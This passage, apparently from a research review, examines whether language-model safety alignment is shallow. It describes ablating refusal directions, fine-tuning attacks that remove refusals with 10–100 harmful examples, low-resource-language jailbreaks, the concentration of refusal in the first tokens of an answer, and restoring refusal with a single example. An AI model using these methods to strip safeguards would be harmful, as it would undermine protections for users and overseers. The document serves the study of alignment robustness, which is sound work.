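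A weaker form of the edit reversed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. Oddly, 33 of those changes were from answering to refusing. Cancelling the direction for moral judgement instead turned 12 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. This result hints at a connection between judgement and refusal even in OLMo 3, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral content influences the refusal decision or the edit disturbed something close to it.

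### Swapping moral content between requests

Reblitz-Richardson tested the connection more directly with pairs of similar requests that had different purposes. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help keeping honest accounts.

The model first processes both requests. It then processes one of them again, but with activations swapped in from the other, and the researcher measures how far this shifts the activations along the refusal direction and along a separate direction for moral judgement. Swapping everything gives the full effect. The next step is to swap only the part of the activations that lies along the main moral directions, starting with one and widening the set to 3, 8 and 16. The result is a "transfer" score:

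R(k) = (shift from swapping k moral directions) / (shift from swapping everything)

If the full swap lowers the refusal signal by 0.08 and a restricted swap lowers it by 0.02, R is 0.25, which means the moral directions account for a quarter of the full swap's effect on the refusal signal.

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
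| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Swapping random directions did almost nothing. Swapping a single harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, at least as much as swapping 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 responds to harm and not to the wider moral content that the model uses when it judges.

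The experiment counts against broad moral content as the main input to refusal, but it doesn't show that a simple harm detector is the whole input. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, about two thirds must come from something else, which could be knowledge about particular dangers or the wording that still differs within each pair.

The refusal scores come from only 42 pairs. At 16 directions, the 95% interval for the refusal score is 0.13 to 0.41, below the judgement score of 0.66. But a related comparison put the gap between judgement and refusal at 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Since this interval includes zero, the gap could be due to chance, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to find out. The refusal curve had a similar shape in the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, though the later pairs were inconclusive on their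 own. The judgement curve used one fixed set of pairs, so the added pairs didn't retest it.

OLMo 3 is also an awkward choice for studying refusal because it refuses so little. On requests ranging from planning a budget to laundering money, it refused at most 17% at any level of seriousness. We may not learn much about models that respond to bad intentions by studying one that barely does. The study has only one author, which is another reason to want other teams to repeat it.

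### Llama 3.1 as an exception

The gap that appeared in OLMo 3 was absent in Llama 3.1 8B, where swapping moral content reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Refusal in this model seems to draw on much of the same moral content as judgement.

Several harm cues together didn't account for the moral content behind refusal. Reblitz-Richardson built a set of four harm directions and measured how much of that content it captured. The set captured 0.21, no more than the 0.24 captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

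The edit to remove refusal also made this model less accurate on the moral questions. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604 (from 36 correct answers to 29), while the refusal rate fell only from 90% to 47.5%. Random changes of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, the model still refused 90% of harmful requests but got four more questions wrong than it had before the edit. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be a side effect of the model refusing less often.

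The finding could, however, come from a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Because the method subtracts averages, the direction can include moral content that merely accompanies refusal, and cancelling it would then damage both. The 2024 experiments nearly eliminated refusal in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of this model, with little effect on general ability. They used different requests and a more extensive edit, and they didn't test moral judgement, so they don't refute the finding. But they raise the possibility that a better-chosen direction would remove more refusals with less damage to moral judgement. The swapping experiment avoids part of this problem because it doesn't remove anything from the model.

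The results also depend on the depth at which the models are compared. Refusal seems to become fixed at an earlier layer in Llama 3.1 than in OLMo 3. At a later layer, adding harmful content still moved Llama 3.1 further towards refusal, but removing it made no clear difference. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared the models at an earlier depth, a reasonable choice but not the only possible one. At that depth, OLMo 3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.24 and 0.66. The difference between the two models is more robust than the difference between refusal and judgement within OLMo 3.

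Results from two other models don't establish which pattern is normal. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral content reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal and harm alone reproduced 0.38, but the test used 19 pairs and the result was officially indeterminate. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal was associated with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the swapping experiment. No single direction removed that model's refusals while leaving its text coherent. Its decisions also depended on its written reasoning. Inserting an argument that a harmless request was dangerous made it refuse in all seven cases, and inserting an argument that a harmful request was safe changed about half of its refusals.

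OLMo 3 mostly fits the add-on reading in the earlier table of predictions, since its refusal direction is largely new and removing it doesn't affect moral judgement. Llama 3.1 fits the integration reading better, because one edit changes both refusal and moral judgement. The models have different developers, data and training, so we can't tell which of these produced the difference. But because the results differ, finding one effective refusal direction in a model doesn't tell us how much moral content is connected to it.

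### Refusal across languages

If a model refuses because it recognises harm, it should refuse in every language in which it recognises harm. *Minionese* tested this with 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure, in 18 languages. It grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text is available. English and Chinese are in the top tier, Arabic and Korean in the second, Hindi and Swahili in the third, and Yoruba and Zulu in the lowest.

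With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier and more than 70% in the two lowest. The researchers also altered the translations in several ways. Llama 3.1 mostly refused in 80% of the combinations of language and alteration in the first tier, 75% in the second and 31% in the third. The share also fell sharply between the second and third tiers for Qwen2.5 and for Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages.

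The models often still represented the harm. For most languages in the top three tiers, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful request higher at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This remained true for third-tier languages in which the model usually complied with harmful requests. In the lowest tier, the classifier's performance on Yoruba and Zulu fell close to guessing in the later layers, so the representation of harm seems to be weak there.

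The explanation in *Minionese* is that harm in these languages points the wrong way to trigger refusal. In its simplified account, a model refuses if an activation x lies far enough along the refusal direction:

refuse if r̂ · x > τ

Suppose the threshold τ is 5 and a harmful request produces a harm signal of length 10. If the signal is at 45 degrees to the refusal direction, it contributes 10 × cos 45°, or about 7.1, and the model refuses. At 85 degrees, it contributes only about 0.9, and the model answers. The researchers measured a related angle, between harm in each language and harm in English. It was 40 to 65 degrees for the top tier and close to 90 degrees for the lowest.

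They also looked for cones like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. In English the cone had several dimensions, but only its main direction worked well in other languages. The remaining directions had little effect in those languages or made harmful and harmless requests harder to separate. The mechanism that the models share across languages is therefore closer to a single direction than to the full English cone.

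These results suggest that refusal covers fewer languages than the model's knowledge of harm does, so representing harm isn't enough to make a model refuse. This gap is easy to explain if safety training added a control using mostly English examples. It also fits the integration reading if training linked refusal to the model's values but the link works reliably only for well-resourced languages.

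The behavioural figures probably overstate the danger in the lowest tiers. The benchmark counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the model misunderstood the request. Such misunderstandings are more likely in languages the model handles poorly. Machine translation of both requests and answers adds further error. The geometric explanation is also correlational. A stronger test would boost the harm signal in a Hindi or Turkish request and check whether the model refuses, but the researchers left such experiments to future work.

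## Retraining on a few examples

Before researchers can remove weights or cancel a direction, they have to find the part of the model that matters for refusal. Fine-tuning doesn't require this, because training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on the new examples. It also needs very few examples, and many researchers have concluded from this that alignment changes only a model's surface. They assume that a behaviour the model loses quickly can't have involved much of the model.

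### How few examples it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then had GPT-4 rate their answers to 330 other harmful requests. With ten examples, the share of answers that got the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% in the Llama 2 7B chat model. With a hundred, the shares reached 91.8% and 80% respectively. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe, so the researchers took the large effect of so few harmful examples as a sign that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes".

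Newer models have been no harder to change. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retrained three more recent open models on 100 harmful examples and raised attack success to between 95% and 99% in all three.

The 2023 test covered 11 categories of harmful request, and ten examples can't have taught the models how to answer in all of them. The examples must have changed whether the models used knowledge they already had, as we would expect under both the add-on and the integration readings.

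### When the examples are harmless

In the 2023 experiments, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on either of two widely used collections of ordinary instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from about 5%, to 32% with one and 24% with the other. Llama 2's rate rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. More recently, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write database queries, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from zero to 12.4%.

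The size of the loss depends on the data and the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which began at 1.5%, rose to 7.6% after training on school mathematics and to 30.9% after training on summaries of conversations. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B stayed below 3% after training on mathematics, summaries or database queries.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations in 2023. The model may forget its safety training because the new data includes no safety examples. Or the new data may counteract that training, because every ordinary example trains the model to answer rather than decline.

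Forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the loss of safety, because mixing safety examples into the training data only partly prevented it. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of ordinary instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples mixed in, the rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. This evidence is limited, though, because training on these examples was simpler than the training that had made the model safe.

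Refusal also weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other topics, in both models and with every harmless dataset. The original safety training may have covered these topics less well, or the models may always have been closer to answering such requests, so that a small shift towards answering affected those requests first.

Harmful examples had a much larger effect than harmless ones, so they must do more than make a model forget its safety training. But a model can also lose some of its refusals after retraining on harmless examples, without learning anything about harm.

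### The first few words

Qi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper defined shallow alignment in terms of the first few tokens, used the same idea to explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. They measured how far a chat model's predictions differ from its base model's at each position in an answer. For a request x and the answer's tokens before position k, the difference is:

D(k) = sum over possible next tokens of P_chat × log(P_chat / P_base)

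This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 at the first position and everything else 0.1, while the base model gives a refusal 0.1 and everything else 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If the probabilities at a later position are 0.6 and 0.4 in the chat model and 0.5 each in the base model, the divergence is only 0.02.

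The researchers gave both models the same harmful answers to 330 requests and computed D(k) throughout each answer. In Llama 2 and Gemma, D(k) was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

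Starting a base model's answers with a refusal can also make it look safe. The Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot", and the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had received any safety training, but both had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

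Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing the opening alone. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor is still 1. Little in the usual training data would lower the second factor. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. A model that learns by trial and reward soon opens every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful continuations that training would penalize.

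Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of the answer most. In the Llama 2 chat model, six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the same kind of training raised the rate only to 4.6%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety mostly by changing how the answer begins.

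Llama 2's safety may not depend only on how its answers begin, though. Even when the chat model had to continue from the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content only 57% of the time. Without the base model's rate in the same test, we can't tell how much post-training lowered that figure.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the concentration to how language models learn. They call a model autoregressively consistent if, after some position, it gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Once the direction of an answer is clear, such a model assigns its continuation a probability close to 1 at each token.

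A model learns little from a token to which it already gives a high probability. If it gives the correct token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose a base model being trained to refuse gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.02, so the push is 0.98. By the middle of the refusal, it gives the next token a probability of 0.95, and the push is 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under strict consistency, later tokens keep contributing little throughout training if the weights move only a short distance overall.

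Real models meet the condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, two Llama base models became much more confident after the first few tokens of an answer, whether it was a refusal or a harmful reply. But Lyu and colleagues count an average probability of around 0.5 as high in ordinary language, where many wordings are acceptable, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. The average may combine near-certain and uncertain tokens, so the mechanism probably explains part of the concentration but not how strong it is.

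If Lyu and colleagues are right, post-training changes little after the opening of a response because the model already learned the rest in pretraining. The integration reading predicts this kind of reuse, but the model may be reusing only its knowledge of how refusals usually continue. A base model given "Once upon a time" will continue with a fairy tale, which doesn't show that it values fairy tales.

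Bach and colleagues also blame weak training signals at later positions, and they call the result incomplete learning. As evidence, they count "base-favoured" tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 near the start of an answer and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary contexts.

These counts don't show that learning was incomplete. Probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes some tokens more likely it has to make others less likely, and the base model will give those others more probability than the trained model does. The counts were highest at the start of the answer, where safety training had changed the model most. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

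Most of the base-favoured tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, so much of the difference between a chat model and its base model is evidently style. Yet when Bach and colleagues penalised these tokens while Llama 3.1 was generating text, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them, harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most ordinary tests changed by less than two points.

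The penalty exaggerates differences that already exist between the two models. Unless it only garbled the harmful answers, the small differences deep into an answer must already favour safety, but too weakly to change the outcome. The concentration at the start of an answer also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different order of preference training suppressed unsafe answers about 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.

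### Whether the model loses track of the harm

A model might continue a harmful answer because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects it and continues anyway. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) favour the first explanation in *From Shallow to Deep*. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the Llama 2 chat model's activations at the end of 100 requests of each kind. The classifier was over 98% accurate at that point, but did little better than guessing after the model had begun a compliant answer.

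This seems to contradict the lasting signal of harm that *Any-Depth Alignment* found, but that signal was strong at marker tokens the researchers inserted into the answer and much weaker at tokens the model wrote itself. Zhou and colleagues applied a classifier trained at another position to activations from the answer. If the model encodes harm differently once it starts writing, that classifier would fail even though the information was still there.

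The model may therefore keep the information it needs to recognise harm without using it to choose each word. This is consistent with a refusal mechanism that acts mainly at the start of an answer, which would explain why training that changes the start has such a large effect.

### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of alignment to the amount of data used for it. The paper treats a language model as a way to compress text. A token that the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to store, so better predictions make the compressed text shorter. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

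Suppose a model has to compress a huge collection of pretraining text, D₁, and a small collection of aligned answers, D₂. A small saving on every token of D₁ is worth more in total than a large saving on every token of D₂, so the best compromise favours D₁. Ji and colleagues derive what happens when someone adds a little new data that fits neither collection. Up to a constant factor, the changes in compression, Δ₁ and Δ₂, are inversely proportional to the sizes of the collections:

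|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less.

If the pretraining data D₁ has a trillion tokens and the alignment data D₂ has 100 million, the ratio is 10,000. Training on new data that adds 0.0001 bits per token to the encoding of pretraining text would then add about one bit per token to the encoding of aligned answers. Each extra bit halves a token's probability, so a typical 20-token refusal would become about a million (2²⁰) times less likely, while the model's general command of language would hardly change.

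The derivation assumes that the collections don't overlap and that the answers in each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are very rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work. A bigger problem for our purposes is the assumption that the model learns from all the data together. Real models learn in stages and usually don't see their pretraining text again during fine-tuning, so the most recent data can have a disproportionate influence.

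To test the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each earlier version on a later one's answers and each later version on an earlier one's. Going back was easier, as measured by loss, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. With the safety data the difference was often small, such as 0.273 versus 0.281 in one case. Going back could also be easier because the later version has already passed through the earlier stage, whatever the size of the pretraining data.

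They also trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but lost their safety faster. This "rebound" was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses the rebound to explain why alignment is fragile.

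But rebound doesn't follow from the inverse relation, and the spring analogy seems to predict the opposite. More alignment data should make the spring stiffer, so the same disturbance should stretch it less. Ji and colleagues explain rebound by the model's greater distance from where pretraining left it, not by the relative size of the datasets.

Fine-tuned models may not return to their pretraining behaviour at all. On the same 330 requests, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, while the chat model reached 87.9% after six updates on harmful examples. Some of the gap may exist because base models are bad at answering questions, but the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested also refused about half of harmful requests, so a model that merely returned to its pretraining behaviour would keep some refusals.

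By this argument, safety should last longer if it is part of the behaviour the model returns to after retraining. Consistent with this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Safe Data* that adding safety judgements throughout a small model's pretraining text reduced its later loss of refusal.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Two earlier studies examined what happens inside a model when fine-tuning seems to remove an ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used mostly small artificial models whose abilities the researchers could control. In one experiment, they trained a model that could count one symbol in a string to count another. They arranged some of the training data so that the two counts always differed by a fixed amount.

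If that amount is three, the model doesn't need to count the new symbol. It can keep its old ability f and add a small step g:

g(f(x)) = f(x) + 3

Jain and colleagues use "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of a model's existing abilities. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought back the old behaviour, and a few training updates on the old task could also revive it. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories, and concluded that a developer could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" while training it for something else.

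This is close to the add-on reading, but the model could do well on the artificial data by finding a shortcut. The researchers could often locate a wrapper when the old ability was only loosely relevant to the new task. Whether refusal in a large chat model works the same way is the point in dispute.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less toxic. Its score on an automatic toxicity measure fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the parts of the model that promote toxic words barely changed. Small changes throughout the layers had shifted the activations so that the model triggered those parts less often. The researchers could reverse the effect by making those parts easier to trigger again.

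Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its values before and after training. But small changes to many weights can add up. If 1,000 weights each increase by 0.01 and each multiplies an input of 1, their combined output increases by 10. The training made small changes throughout the model, whereas the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found were usually confined to a few components.

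Both studies used small models with far less post-training than current assistants receive. Newer results from Orgad and colleagues suggest that the older conclusion still holds for the ability to write harmful answers, but not for how a model organises that ability.

### How fast refusal comes back

If fine-tuning erased refusal, a model would have to learn it again. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training it takes to restore refusal. They used a search procedure to choose one refusal from 256 candidates, then retrained the damaged models on that single example.

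| Model | Original attack success | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up refusing more harmful requests than they had originally. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights recovered within ten passes over the example, or about ten updates. The 7-billion-weight model did so whether it had seen 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Six updates had removed most of this model's refusals in the 2024 experiment, so recovery took about as long as the removal.

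Choosing the example carefully helped but wasn't essential. In a damaged Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, retraining on one refusal about a single kind of harm lowered the rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on the kind. More general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less. Retraining on a refusal about one topic can therefore restore refusals on other topics, which fits the evidence from activations that different refusals share one control.

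Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed to the fact that training on a refusal changes the weights along only a few dimensions. In four models, 20 dimensions accounted for 86 to 95% of the change. Any short example would give a similar result, because each token can add only one dimension to the change in a table of weights. Their more informative finding is that the change from a single general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with the average change from many, on a scale where 1 means that the two share the same main directions. Different refusals evidently change the model in much the same way.

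Recovery hardly affected performance on mathematics, summaries and database queries. But those tests don't measure whether a model refuses too many harmless requests, as Orgad and colleagues' edited Llama model did when asked for financial advice.

The 2023 experiments had made recovery look harder. When Qi and colleagues mixed ten safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers 72.1% of the time, and with 100 safety examples it did so 23% of the time. They trained on both kinds of example together, while Zhang and colleagues trained on their single refusal last and by itself. The models also differed, but the contrast suggests that order matters a great deal. Ji and colleagues' theorem can't represent the effect of order, because it treats all the data as arriving together. A strong pull towards pretraining should also have made refusal slower to return than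 to disappear.

The speed of fine-tuning measures how accessible refusing and complying are to the model. It doesn't measure how much of the model takes part in either, so the fast removal of alignment doesn't show that the alignment was thin. Similarly, someone who speaks both French and English can switch between them on hearing a single sentence, but the speed of the switch doesn't show how much of the brain either language uses.

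That is consistent with both readings. Training could quickly rebuild a small add-on or reconnect refusal to values that had remained in the model. It could also find a new route to refusal, much as fine-tuning seemed to find a new route to complying with harmful requests when Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights.

Researchers could test whether anything survived the damage by giving the same single refusal to a model that has learned to follow instructions but never had safety training. If the damaged model recovers faster than the other model learns to refuse, it has kept something from its safety training. Psychologists use a similar comparison to study human memory, because people often relearn a forgotten list faster than they first learned it. LIMA is loose evidence that the damaged model might recover faster, since LIMA still handled several malicious prompts unsafely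 after training on a few examples of refusal.

Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the surviving part was a dormant filter or a broader set of values. To find out, researchers would have to measure more than refusal. For example, they could check whether retraining on one example of refusal also restores lost warnings or honesty, and whether retraining on an example of honesty restores refusal.

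## How small the parts behind other abilities are

If a tiny component or change can also control mathematical reasoning, which few people would call superficial, then the small size of the parts behind refusal is weak evidence of how deep alignment goes. Safety should be unusual in this respect on the add-on reading, but not on the integration reading.

### Thirteen numbers for mathematics

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a language model's mathematics by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already follow instructions and do some mathematics. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%, within 5% of the accuracy from retraining all of its roughly 7.6 billion weights. With 120 trained numbers, it reached 95%.

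The 13 numbers are not 13 of the model's own weights. The method leaves each weight table W as it is and adds a change to it:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the weight table's own strongest ranks, and each P is a random table that stays fixed throughout. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which different weight tables can share. Changing one of these numbers shifts weights all over the model in a fixed pattern, so the change isn't confined to a small part of the model even though very few numbers are trained.

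The gain on word problems may overstate what the model learned. In another set of experiments, the same model started at 88.2% on these problems and reached 91.8% after training 13 numbers, so some of the larger improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. On six tests of harder problems, which left more room for improvement, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full retraining, which reached 55.2%.

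This worked only with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each correct one. Morris and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. With this method, the model reached 83% when they trained 13 numbers and only 84% when they trained 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

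Their explanation is that the two methods ask the model to store different amounts of information. Supervised training pushes the model to predict every token of an example, including incidental choices of wording. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model needs half a bit to predict each one, it contains 50 bits, few of which concern the mathematics. Reinforcement learning adds only the news of which attempts were right. For k attempts at a problem, each with a probability p of success, that is at most:

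k × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))] bits

Four attempts provide 4 bits of information if the model succeeds half the time, and about 1.9 bits if it succeeds 90% of the time. The wording also varies between attempts, but it isn't consistently correlated with the reward, so its effects tend to cancel out. A very small update can hold this cleaner signal, while in supervised training the update has to use much of its capacity for phrasing. Morris and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it separately.

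At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, even fewer than the paragraph-length programs in the task-complexity experiments. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. So a shallow update can improve a deep ability, because most of the ability was already there.

The result may not extend far beyond this case. The experiments covered only mathematics, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same score, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

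### An older measure of the same thing

Researchers knew well before this that fine-tuning needs few free numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers, which a fixed random rule P spread across all the model's weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(z), where z is a list of d numbers

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a chosen standard, in this case 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, the intrinsic dimension was about 200 for deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another and about 800 for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

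The 90% standard is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the small version has to score only 81%, and guessing between two options gets half right. But the trends in intrinsic dimension are informative. It fell steadily during pretraining, was lower in larger models, and was higher for harder tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret it as the length of the shortest description of a task given the pretrained model, which is close to the later idea of conditional task complexity.

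On this interpretation, a small update suggests that the model learned most of what it needed during pretraining. Neither the size of the update nor task complexity can show whether refusal uses the model's values.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

The 13-number method forces the update to be small. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined models whose developers could change every weight. It compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, including several kinds of preference training. These algorithms changed between 4% and about 32% of the weights, while supervised training changed at least 85%.

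Almost every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights, so they did not form a compact module. The changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Retraining only these weights, with the rest frozen, produced almost the same model.

The share of weights that training changes seems to depend heavily on how familiar the training text is to the model. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning usually uses text the model has just written, so less needs to change. A developer could therefore teach similar behaviour by changing few of the weights or most of them, depending on whether the model itself wrote the examples.

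Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00003 will usually leave the stored weight the same. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted weights as unchanged if they differed by 0.00001 or less. When these small differences were included, the share of changed weights rose from 4% to 28% in one model and from 19% to 48% in another.

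Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test and found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in a newer set of models. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they made each training step larger, and they cite work in which storing the weights at higher precision had much the same effect.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4% of one model's stored weights looked the same from one training step to the next, although many of the changes too small to appear would show up later. Zhu and colleagues argue that the shape of the pretrained model concentrates larger changes in certain weights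 and leaves tiny ones elsewhere. In five training runs from the same model on different data, the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes different runs as taking different shortcuts, which is compatible with this overlap because two runs can change the same weights in different ways.

These findings weaken any argument that alignment must be shallow because post-training changes few weights. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming also appears to change few weights, and the exact share that changes depends as much on the number format as on learning.

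### A single weight that a whole model depends on

A component can also be small in the sense that removing very little does a lot of damage. The extreme case is the "super weight". In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one such weight in Llama 7B to zero. The model began to write gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 of its other largest weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one point.

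The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large signal and produces an enormous activation. Later layers receive this activation unchanged, whatever the prompt. The super weight also makes common words such as "the" less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%. Restoring only the enormous activation brought average accuracy back to about 50%, so the weight must also have other effects.

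Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, and these weights were in the same places before and after instruction training. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar imbalance among larger units, the sub-networks called experts that make up some models.

A behaviour can use the whole model and still fail when someone removes a very small part. Removing one number can ruin a model's command of language because the billions of other weights developed around that number and now depend on it, much as every appliance in a house depends on the main fuse. Nobody concludes from this that command of language is a thin layer, or that it is stored in one number.

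In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the largest weights and nothing happened. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be a poor way to find them, since the super weight in Llama 7B isn't that model's largest weight.

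They also tested whether the weights whose removal harms a model most are the best ones to train. They took a small model, OLMo 1B, which scored 61% on simple science questions, and trained only its most prominent weights. Accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of table raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though this result comes from a single run. Yu and colleagues had listed just two super weights for this model, so nearly all of the trained weights were large but not super weights. Even so, the experiment shows that a weight can be important to a working model without being useful for changing it.

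### Which comparisons with safety are fair

The size of an update measures how much training has to add to a particular starting model, while the size of a component measures how much a finished model can lose before a behaviour stops. A model that learned mathematics through an update of 13 numbers may therefore use many more than 13 to do mathematics.

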